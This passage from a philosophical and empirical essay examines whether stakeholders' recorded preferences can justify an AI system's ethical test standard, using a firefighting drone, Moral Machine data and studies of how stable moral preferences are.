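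In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why we should improve people's attitudes before relying on them if those attitudes are what make things right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. People maintain a watch because the time doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and they would have no such reason to maintain it. Enoch thinks that attitudes are similar, since anyone who corrects them seems to assume an independent right answer for them to match. Defenders of theories that base rightness on attitudes therefore face a dilemma. It is natural to treat actual desires as authoritative, but doing so gives absurd results. Idealised desires give better results but lack that natural authority.

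Sobel replies with a different comparison. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester makes sure the person is equally hungry for each flavour and has no toothpaste taste in their mouth. The tester does this so that the person reacts to what the ice cream actually tastes like, and needn't assume that one flavour is really the best. Information does the same for desires, because a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. The resident who wants the drone to spray because she thinks the retardant is water doesn't really want what the drone would do.

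This is a good answer for information, and Sobel restricts it to what is good for a person. It doesn't obviously justify impartiality. A householder who wants her own house saved at her neighbour's expense may understand both outcomes perfectly, so her desire need not rest on a false picture. Someone who sets that desire aside needs another reason, perhaps that a judgement has to be impartial to count as moral. That may be true, but it's a claim about morality that the engineer has to defend and can't learn from the survey.

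In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel, Enoch grants that his argument doesn't apply to theories that openly propose to replace our ordinary idea of value with a more defensible one. An engineer could do this by stating that "right" in the test report means "what informed and impartial residents would choose". The fire department would then know what the word meant, although a critic could still ask why the department should care about rightness in that sense.

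### Reading a score without settling metaethics

Suppose again that the drone matches its stakeholders' recorded preferences in 90% of cases. What we can conclude from this about the drone's ethics depends on what, if anything, makes a choice right.

| View | What makes the drone's choice right | What the 90% shows |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A fact independent of attitudes | Evidence of rightness, if stakeholders are reliable |
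| Actual preferences decide | Stakeholders prefer it | The drone is right in about 90% of cases |
| Idealised preferences decide | Stakeholders would prefer it under better conditions | It depends on how many answers would change |
| Relativism | It fits the attitudes of a particular group | At most, rightness relative to that group |
| Non-cognitivism | No fact; "right" expresses approval | What stakeholders want, which others may or may not endorse |
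| Error theory | Nothing | A match with preferences and no more |

If 80% of the recorded answers would stay the same after idealisation, the drone is right in 70% to 90% of cases. The range is the same if preferences are instead evidence of independent moral facts and are correct 80% of the time.

The last two rows don't rule out ethical comparisons between systems, at least for a non-cognitivist. On that view, someone who says that drone A behaves better than drone B, because B keeps spraying gardens for no benefit, is expressing a preference between two kinds of conduct. She can give reasons, apply the same standard to other drones, and change her mind when she learns more. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" aims to show how moral judgements can work like this in argument without being beliefs about moral facts.

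Smith thinks we would lose something important if nobody could give a rational defence of caring about justice. We could dislike people who don't care about it, he argues, as we might dislike someone who grins all the time, but we couldn't sensibly disapprove of them. In the same way, a citizen of Leningrad who loves the city can't sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, because the difference comes down to where each grew up. Blackburn, whom Smith quotes, calls a proof that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy" and thinks people can be selfish or malignant without reasoning badly.

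Blackburn's position is enough to support an evaluation. A fire department can reject a drone that lets a minority's houses burn without proving that the drone's supporters are irrational, just as it can refuse to hire a cruel firefighter. An error theorist thinks "A is ethically better than B" is never true, but can still say that A meets a stated standard more often than B. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest something similar for all researchers, which is to talk about values instead of ethics and specify whose values they mean.

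In both cases, no moral fact makes stakeholders' preferences the right standard, so the department needs a reason to choose them. It might think that people who have to live under the drone should have a say in what it does, regardless of how well they judge.

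## Preferences as a source of legitimacy

A resident who loses a local vote on where to build a fire station can accept the result without thinking the majority was right, because she had the same vote as everyone else and nobody could have proved which site was best. If residents are entitled to a say in the drone's standard for the same reasons, an engineer can use their preferences without showing that those preferences track or determine what is right.

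The argument has four steps:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how much chemical damage is worth accepting to stop a fire, and nobody can prove who is right.
2. Whatever standard the drone follows, some people will have to live with a moral view they reject.
3. Imposing a moral view on people needs a justification, and nobody can supply one here by showing that the view is correct.
4. Giving everyone affected a fair say in the standard supplies a justification that doesn't depend on its being correct.

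Steingrüber and Baum describe this as a political justification that compensates for a missing theoretical one. Gabriel (2020) takes a similar view of AI generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Benjamin Gregg, who studies government, proposes treating bioethical decisions as ones that cannot be "correct" but can be "procedurally legitimate".

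Steingrüber and Baum think the main wrong to avoid is coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of its developers' moral views, the developers restrict what its user can do. But they coerce her only if she can't easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. By this test, the coercion argument is stronger for the drone than for most software, because a householder can avoid the drone only by moving. The department also exposes the householder to a toxic chemical. Taebi (2016) argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that people have a moral right to be informed about risks that others impose on them and to consent to those risks. He accepts that an engineering project can't give everyone a veto, so the householder can expect at most a share in a collective decision.

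The department could also justify its decision without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum mention the rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the department is 60% confident in a theory on which spraying is 2 points better than waiting, and 40% confident in one on which it is 5 points worse. The expected difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so the drone should wait. The department has reached this answer without consulting any residents, who could object that the confidence levels are the department's own and that residents have to live with the consequences.

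### What a score supports

On the political view, a score can at best support the claim that the drone acts by a standard its stakeholders could accept, not the claim that it acts rightly.

A drone that departs from stakeholders' preferences may have avoided their mistakes, if those preferences are only evidence of what is right. But if the preferences are a source of legitimacy, the departure counts against the drone even when it chose better, because nobody authorised it to overrule the stakeholders. On that view, 80% is the right score for a drone that is always right but departs from a legitimate standard in 20% of fires.

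The score measures only how closely the drone follows the standard. Whether stakeholders could accept that standard depends on how the department arrived at it. Suppose one department invites residents to set the standard and hears their objections, while another pays for survey answers from people who don't know how their answers will be used. Both drones could score 90%, but only the first department could claim that its residents had a say in the standard.

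Majority support also isn't enough to show that people "could accept" a standard. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which evaluates written principles for AI, draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. If 60 residents vote for a standard and 40 vote against it, the count doesn't show whether the 40 have reason to accept it.

### Acceptance, acceptability and correctness

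Taebi defines social acceptance as a community accepting or merely tolerating a technology. He defines ethical acceptability as involving reflection on the moral issues the technology raises. For the political argument, acceptability depends on whether people who were informed and fairly treated could reasonably agree to a decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision is correct.

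The three don't always occur together in Taebi's main example, a repository that several countries would share for burying their nuclear waste. Suppose a poor country agrees to host it because it badly needs the money. Even though the country has accepted the waste, the terms may be unacceptable if its consent reflects the richer countries' power over it. The site could still be the right one. Taebi points out that sharing a repository gives countries a wider choice of rock formations, which could protect people far in the future who can't take part in any vote. Equal countries could also reach a fair agreement on a site that later leaks.

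Preference data record something close to acceptance. An engineer who cites a match with residents' choices as evidence of legitimacy has to show that the residents' acceptance was informed and freely given. Even then, the standard might be wrong. *Position* (2026) makes this point about proposals to base AI systems on pooled preferences, noting that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms.

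### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a procedure for making policy that is both politically legitimate and ethically defensible. The paper develops the procedure using people's answers about driverless cars in the Moral Machine experiment.

They first explain why such answers can't set policy directly. Even a rule of following the strongest preferences requires choosing whose to follow, because visitors from broadly Asian countries preferred sparing the law-abiding more strongly than sparing the young. More importantly, some preferences should have no influence, however strong they are. The website had no question about whether a car should save members of the visitor's own ethnic group first, but smaller studies have found that some people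 discriminate by race in such dilemmas. People's answers can also depend on their mood or the wording of the question, and majority rule can let a majority exploit a minority.

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" for deciding whom a car should spare. Savulescu and colleagues disagree for three reasons. No ethical theory commands general agreement, so policymakers who relied on theory alone could pick whichever one suited their biases. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, so excluding everyone else's would risk a "tyranny of the unusual few". And policy in a liberal democracy is legitimate only if the public has a role in shaping it. They infer that public support is a reason in favour of a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

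They also reject letting each owner program their own car. In an earlier survey, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when participants rated their willingness to buy each kind from 1 to 100, they gave about 50 to a car that protected them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. The cars people choose for themselves can therefore undermine a rule they support for society.

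The proposed procedure adapts Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgements about cases and their general principles until they fit together. The collective version uses the public's judgements and has two main stages.

The first is screening. Researchers discard answers that change with the order or wording of the questions, and check that respondents understand the issue and have time to reflect, and that the sample represents the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Smaller studies of behaviour can help correct the results of a large survey.

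In the second stage, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public compares the remaining preferences with competing ethical theories and principles. A preference gains support with each reasonable theory it fits, partly because people who hold different theories can all endorse the resulting policy. The group dismisses even a widespread preference if all or most reasonable theories reject it. The group doesn't try to settle which theory is true, and its recommendation still has to go through the democratic process.

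Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data on driverless cars robust enough to illustrate the second stage. They compared some of the preferences with three theories. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in their simplified version, favours what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the accident they would be. The Kantian view forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit, and they associate it with the German ethics commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features. They also used a separate survey to consider disability, which the Moral Machine left out.

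| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports | Supports | Rejects | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large | Rejects | Possibly relevant for large gaps |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Dismissed |
| Save people without disabilities | Depends on how disability affects well-being | May support if the disability is very severe | Rejects | Needs more research |

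The survey data had little effect on the results here, since a majority vote among the three theories would have given much the same results without a survey. The choice of theories matters more. If a second strictly egalitarian theory had replaced utilitarianism, two of the three theories would have counted against saving more people. Public preferences should have most influence where theories conflict, but Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for those cases.

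Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), also concedes that it isn't clear when to revise a theory and when to revise an intuition. In a survey on ventilators, people strongly preferred saving a younger patient to an older one even if both would live equally long afterwards. Utilitarianism doesn't support this preference, so Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because they have had less of a good life. That may be right, but a group that can add principles after seeing the survey will nearly always find one that fits a popular preference.

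Screening could greatly change a system's score. Suppose residents' choices provide the answer key for 100 fires, and in 15 of them the majority simply favoured the richer street. The drone matches the key in 90 fires, and all ten mismatches are among those 15. If the group dismisses the preference for richer streets and drops those fires, the drone's score rises from 90% to 100%. Savulescu and colleagues also want someone to audit a vehicle's real decisions against ethical theories, so evaluation would continue after release even for a system that had scored well.

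*Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, 2026) compares the collective procedure with referendums on whether health services should consider patients' responsibility for their own illness when resources are scarce. A referendum lets the public decide directly, but a voter who thinks smokers should have lower priority only if they have refused help to quit can't express that with a yes or a no. Tsiakiri and colleagues argue that the procedure can record such conditions, collect people's reasons and screen out prejudice, and that this can give it stronger "substantive" legitimacy.

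The Moral Machine has the same weakness as a referendum, since a click records neither conditions nor reasons. But a referendum has the advantage of counting every valid vote, including those an expert would call prejudiced. The comparison, co-written by one of the procedure's inventors, may undervalue this. A resident whose answer the experts have screened out may feel she had no say, even if the resulting policy is better.

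### Whether pooling views only moves the moral choices

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) doubt that pooling people's views can replace moral reasoning. Their example is software that decides whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph that documents the horrors of war and shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive.

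In one version, the software uses three features. The child's nudity counts for removing the post and against keeping it. The photograph's historical importance counts for keeping it and against removing it. Its being in the public domain counts for keeping it and is neutral about removal. If the software counts the points in favour of each option, keeping the post wins by two to one. If each option is judged only by its most decisive feature, taken to be historical importance for removal and nudity for keeping, both options come out negative and tie. If any negative feature rules an option out, neither is permissible. The features and their values are the same each time, so the outcome depends on the rule for combining them.

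Baum and Slavkovik argue that a platform that polled its users to avoid choosing such a rule would still have to decide who has standing, how to measure their views and how to combine them. For instance, it would have to decide whether Phan Thi Kim Phúc's opinion should count for more than a stranger's, whether to ask people if the picture is offensive or if it should stay up, and whether a minority could block the result. These are moral choices too, and pooling views often hides them inside a trained model or a vaguely defined procedure.

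Deciding to hold a vote is a moral choice. Robinson, in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who prefers a political solution to a search for the right answer is judging which of the two is less morally risky. Steingrüber and Baum add that a democratic procedure relies on contested principles, such as the equality of votes, and therefore needs its own justification. If the department adopts only what everyone accepts, the result may not be enough to guide the drone. Residents will agree on the easy cases but disagree about gardens and houses, where a majority would again be imposing its view.

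A defender can accept all this and still reply that legitimacy doesn't require neutral choices. Parliaments also depend on contested decisions about who may vote and how to count votes, and citizens can regard the laws as legitimate if those decisions are public and open to change. Baum and Slavkovik come close to this position. They don't reject pooling, and they write that without moral consensus, the best available procedure makes its assumptions explicit, allows scrutiny and stays open to revision.

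The reply answers the charge that pooling moves the moral choices, but it makes the charge of opacity more serious. If legitimacy depends on people being able to see and challenge these choices, a standard that hides them has none. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a real challenge requires a duty to respond to substantial points, a public register of appeals and the resulting changes, and a second look that is "more than theatrical". Participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of group decision-making, asked for similar things. One wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass", and others wanted to revise failed proposals. But another participant questioned the process only when a proposal failed, so openness won't satisfy everyone who loses.

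### Whether answering a survey is participation

People can have a say in a decision only if they know they are helping to make it. Taebi recounts how a company asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without explaining that it would enrich uranium. The communities nominated sites, but they could hardly have consented to a radiation risk that nobody had described to them.

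Visitors to the Moral Machine knew that the questions were about driverless cars. But if the project was originally meant only to describe preferences, as one of its creators says, visitors can hardly have agreed to let researchers count their clicks as votes on how cars should behave. A visitor in 2016 also could not have foreseen that researchers would later use the results to score language models.

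Visitors also had no way to explain a choice or reject both outcomes. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, raise this kind of problem for algorithms that assign pupils to schools. They argue that collecting and combining preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm, and that satisfying individual preferences may hinder social justice when resources are limited. For example, a family can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to demand more funding for the nearest one. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) suggests that participants may also need ways to debate and reconcile their values, which visitors who answered alone did not have.

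Finally, participants need to be able to object to the result. A visitor who disliked Noothigattu and colleagues' summary model could not vote on whether to adopt it.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, conclude that crowdsourced judgements provide neither enough evidence nor political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that crowdsourcing is only a technique for putting a standard into a system, and that either experts or the affected public could choose that standard. Their defence also implies that asking many people questions doesn't make a standard democratic. The Moral Machine's visitors took part in research but not in a decision. In the SEED-SET experiments, a language model answered the questions instead of people.

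A fire department could do better with moderate effort. It could tell residents that their answers will set the drone's test standard, let them give reasons and reject both options, publish the draft standard and the choices behind it, and answer objections by a fixed date. These steps would make the survey part of a process that gives residents a say.

### Rights as limits

Under the political argument, everyone affected gets a say because each of them counts equally, so a majority can't consistently use its say to deny others that standing. If a community wants the drone to let a despised minority's houses burn, its standard is illegitimate, however large or well informed the majority is, because the minority could not reasonably accept it. Gabriel, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, likewise argues that certain AI systems must support citizens' rights as well as meet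 a standard of public justification.

Some of these limits are already law. Savulescu notes that in many countries it is probably unlawful to deny children with Down syndrome an equal chance of a heart transplant because of their expected quality of life. Yet in the survey that he and his colleagues used, people always put those without disabilities first, even when the disability was mild. An allocation system tested against these answers would score higher if it discriminated in ways that may be illegal.

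Other rights reserve a decision for one person. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Amartya Sen's condition that certain individuals should have the final say on certain matters. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block it, other users' views shouldn't determine what her phone shows. However, Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people have such rights, no rule can always respect them and also always follow a preference that everyone shares.

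An engineer should test for violations of rights separately, because an average score can hide them. A drone that matches residents' preferences in 98 of 100 fires and violates someone's rights in the other two still scores 98%. The engineer can't identify those two fires from the latent utility fitted to residents' choices, because that utility only ranks options.

People also disagree about what rights there are. The German commission prohibits any distinction by age, while Savulescu and colleagues think a large difference in age might matter. A system can also follow the wording of a prohibition but defeat its purpose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people in the UK believed that age limits for ventilators would break discrimination law. According to Savulescu, doctors instead used a category called "frailty", which the law didn't protect and which served as a proxy for a patient's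 chance of survival, remaining years and quality of life. An engineer therefore has to check who is harmed as well as which features the system uses. A drone with no information about residents' ethnicity could still let a minority's houses burn if it protects the most expensive streets first.

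## What stakeholders' answers measure, and how stable they are

Each justification for using stakeholders' preferences requires different information about the stakeholders. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of what is right needs to know what residents judge to be right. On Lewis's theory, the engineer needs to know what residents want to want. The fire department needs to know what residents would accept in order to claim legitimacy. A survey records only which of two outcomes a resident clicked on.

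### What one question measures

Psychologists call an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or trust, a "construct". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support treating people's answers as a measure of a particular construct. Answers can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, a resident who always clicks on the left-hand picture gives the same answer whenever she sees the same screen, but her answers don't measure her views on fires.

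Suppose the survey asks "Which outcome is better?" If the drone sprays, it saves a house but contaminates three gardens. If it waits, the gardens stay clean but the house burns down. A resident who owns one of the gardens could answer in several ways, depending on what she thinks the question means:

| What she reports | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Wait | One of the gardens is hers |
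| What she would choose at the controls | Spray | Her neighbours would blame her for the burnt house |
| What she judges right | Wait | Nobody may contaminate a garden without the owner's consent |
| What she values | Spray | She wants to be someone who puts homes before gardens |

If she clicks on "wait", the engineer can't tell whether she has expressed a selfish wish or a moral judgement.

The economist John Harsanyi drew a related distinction in 1955. A person's subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, whatever their basis, including self-interest. Her ethical preferences are the ones she has when she forces herself to be impartial, for example by imagining that she is equally likely to be any of the people affected. The two can conflict. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates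 moral preferences, which concern harm to others and are meant to be impartial, from preferences about one's own benefit.

An engineer can test whether the clicks express ethical preferences. A random half of the residents could see a map on which one of the contaminated gardens is their own, while the other half see the same fire in a street of strangers. If the two groups answer differently, self-interest is affecting the answers.

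A full validation takes much more work. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) first defined its subject as how far users perceive that a system shares their values, goals and preferences. The team collected 1,429 questions from earlier research, shortened the list, had seven experts judge what was left, and tested the remaining questions on 607 users. A further 259 people helped to confirm that the final 13 questions measured two things: whether the system seems to understand the user's values and whether it acts on them. The team also compared the scores with established measures of related concepts such as trust. The scale still measures perception, so a resident could feel that a drone shares her values when it doesn't.

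Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of them about training systems. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% used principles instead.

The way they chose the papers probably raised the 82%. They started from four influential papers, at least three of which train systems on human preferences or feedback, and sampled from the most-cited papers that refer to those four. But the classification is fairly reliable, since pairs of readers agreed on it 85.5% of the time. Their finding that 53% of the papers treat values as static is much less reliable, because readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

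Preferences can also be a poor guide to values because different values can produce the same choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this problem. Each model saw up to 40 choices by an imaginary user in which a moral value always coincided with a superficial feature. For example, the user always picked the option that was both less harmful and more formal in style. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the less harmful option was the informal one. Averaged over nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time.

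The user's record supported both predictions equally well, so the 30% reflects the models' assumptions rather than a misreading of the record. A formula fitted to residents' choices has the same problem. If the option that saves more homes also saves the more expensive ones in every test fire, the engineer can't tell whether the residents care about the number of homes or their price. Varying the features independently, as the Moral Machine did, solves this only for the features the engineer has thought of.

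### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked US residents several questions about the same kind of car. Savulescu and colleagues cite these surveys' figures on approving of such cars and buying them. Approval was 76% when the car sacrificed one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

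In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying. The algorithm that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three.

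They also disliked the idea of legally enforcing such sacrifices. In the fifth survey, average agreement with enforcement stayed below the midpoint of a 100-point scale in every scenario, although participants rated the sacrifices themselves as highly moral. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

These answers are consistent. A person can admire a sacrifice, hope that others will make it, and still refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice her or to support a law that requires the sacrifice. But the self-sacrificing car would pass a test based on people's moral judgements and probably fail one based on the rules they are willing to live under. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that they recorded public attitudes when the issue was very new, and that those attitudes might change.

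### Adding an option for equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) examined what happens when people can ask for equal treatment instead. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, each randomly assigned to one of two versions of a survey. In one version, participants had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or women to save men, with similar questions for age, fitness, status and other features. The other version added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

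When people had to pick a group to save, 87.7% chose women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. People were randomly assigned to one version of the question, so presumably most of them would have chosen women in the first version and equal treatment in the second. If the percentages hold for everyone, at least 85.6% would have. Someone who wants cars to ignore gender may still use it as a tie-breaker when they have to save one group.

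The choice of version could reverse a test's result. Suppose a car ignores gender and so spares the woman in half of the dilemmas that pit one man against one woman. It would score 50% if the answer key required saving women, but it would be correct every time if the key required ignoring gender.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although it could equally have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study of 843 people, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues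 point out that the new wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

They also released unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The settings of 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For four factors that had mattered little in the dilemmas, including gender, the most common setting was equal treatment. Social status was the exception, because people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

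Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had moved the relevant slider, but those users may still have stopped too close to where it started.

The methods' results differ most on age. Participants favoured the young in both the dilemmas and the sliders, but about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may have one stable set of preferences that the methods bring out differently, or that their preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. In the second case, better wording can't uncover a person's real answer, because she doesn't have one yet.

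### Imagined and real choices

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with 192 students in a laboratory. Each student saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only imagined the situation and said whether they would press the button.

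Students who imagined the choice were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as students who faced real cages. According to ScienceAlert, 66% of those who imagined it said they would shock the single mouse. That leaves 34% who would not, which implies about 17% among the students who faced real cages.

One or two weeks before the session, the 192 students had rated how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten trolley-style dilemmas. Their ratings did not predict who pressed the button. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculate that a sample this large had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they found between the ratings and the imagined choice.

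The students first judged what was appropriate when people would die, then decided what to do about mice, so the two tasks differed in both what they measured and who would be harmed. The result therefore doesn't show that the students' moral judgements were mistaken or insincere. Colman, Gold and Pulford also point out, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, that the victims and the type of harm changed. ScienceAlert adds that some participants said afterwards that they had seen through the set-up.

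A newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, had participants choose between letting two people receive painful shocks and having a third person shocked instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper, reports 438 participants. Hypothetical answers are therefore some guide to real choices, but an engineer can't assume they are a good guide.

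Each participant in the newer experiment faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to share the harm more fairly. They cared about who had suffered in the first round, so their moral views hadn't necessarily changed. A formula that scores each choice separately would leave out who had suffered earlier.

### The same question on ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers when no relevant fact has changed. In each question, participants chose which of two patients who needed a kidney should get the only one available. They answered 60 questions in each of ten sessions, held five days a week for two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session. To make them harder to recognise, the researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients'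 features.

In Study One, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, number of children, past drinking and past crimes. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who gave at least 300 answers. In Study Two, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight, and participants answered each repeated question twice a session. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 gave enough answers.

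A participant's stability on a question is the percentage of times she chose the patient she picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient in 16 of 20 presentations is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

One contested pair in Study Two shows how hard the choices were. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, and their stability averaged 86.4%.

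Average stability on the other two contested pairs was 85.8% and 87.9%. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, it was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On contested pairs, some participants never changed their answer, while others chose each patient equally often. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six questions. In Study One, only one pair was as contested as intended, and stability on it was 89.7%.

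Carelessness doesn't explain much of this instability. In Study Two, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair described above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. The number of differences between the patients wasn't the main cause either, since participants were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed in all five features.

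The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found for the instability was that participants changed their minds on close calls. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers, used it to calculate a priority score for each patient, and compared the difference between the two patients' scores with the participant's stability. On contested pairs, the correlation was 0.43. The study can't prove that closeness causes instability, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that closer choices will be less stable. Under the model, a person picks the better of two outcomes about 95% of the time if they differ by 3 units of latent utility, but only about 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

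A person with a fixed latent utility can therefore give somewhat unstable answers, but the weights in that utility can't change from one day to the next. To look for such changes, the researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each participant's answers from each session. They then used these models to predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible comparisons in Study Two.

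| Models compared in Study Two | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule, applied perfectly each time | 88.6% |

The last row is needed because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. The researchers invented a rule that always put waiting time first, then elderly dependents, and so on, and trained models on its answers to the same questions. Even these models agreed only 88.6% of the time. A perfectly consistent rule would therefore produce 11.4 percentage points of the 20.4% disagreement between a real person's sessions. The remaining nine points suggest that people changed how they decided, although a strict order of priorities may also be easier for decision trees to learn than the way a person balances several features.

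People's measured agreement with themselves is only six points higher than their agreement with others, but the real gap is probably wider. The comparison between people used models built from all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within one person used models built from one session each. More data makes a model less erratic, which raises agreement between people relative to agreement within one person.

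Boerstler and colleagues studied only one kind of choice, using small American samples of people with no personal stake in the decisions. But they cite earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers about whether someone should make the sacrifice.

### What unstable answers do to a score

Suppose an engineer asks each stakeholder every question once and uses the answers as the key. On Study Two's contested pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 13% of the time. A system that always gave each stakeholder's usual answer would therefore lose about 13% of the marks on those pairs, even though no fixed set of answers could represent the stakeholder better.

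Stakeholders would score even lower than the system if they were tested against their own earlier answers. Suppose a stakeholder gives her usual answer 87% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers to the same question match if both are usual (0.87² ≈ 75.7%) or both are unusual (0.13² ≈ 1.7%), so she would score about 77%, ten points below the system.

The effect on a whole test depends on its mix of easy and contested cases. If 60 of 100 cases are easy and 40 are contested, with stability like that in Study Two, the highest expected score is about 94%. If all the cases are contested, it is about 87%. A drone that scores 85% on both tests is about 9 points below the limit on the first and 2 points below it on the second. An engineer needs to know how stable the stakeholders' answers are to interpret either score.

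Pooling many people's answers cancels out some of the instability, but the majority can still change when opinion is evenly divided. In the first contested pair, the first patient had 52.9% support. If the 52 participants each answered once more, with the same individual variation, that patient would fail to win a majority about one time in three. A much larger sample would make the result more stable, unless most people changed in the same way, for example by becoming tired.

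### Whether people were wavering or learning

A person who changes her answer may have thought of a better one, though the discussion so far has treated her usual answer as the target. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied such changes with more participants. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of choices about which patient should get a kidney, with each patient now described by eight features. They analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question.

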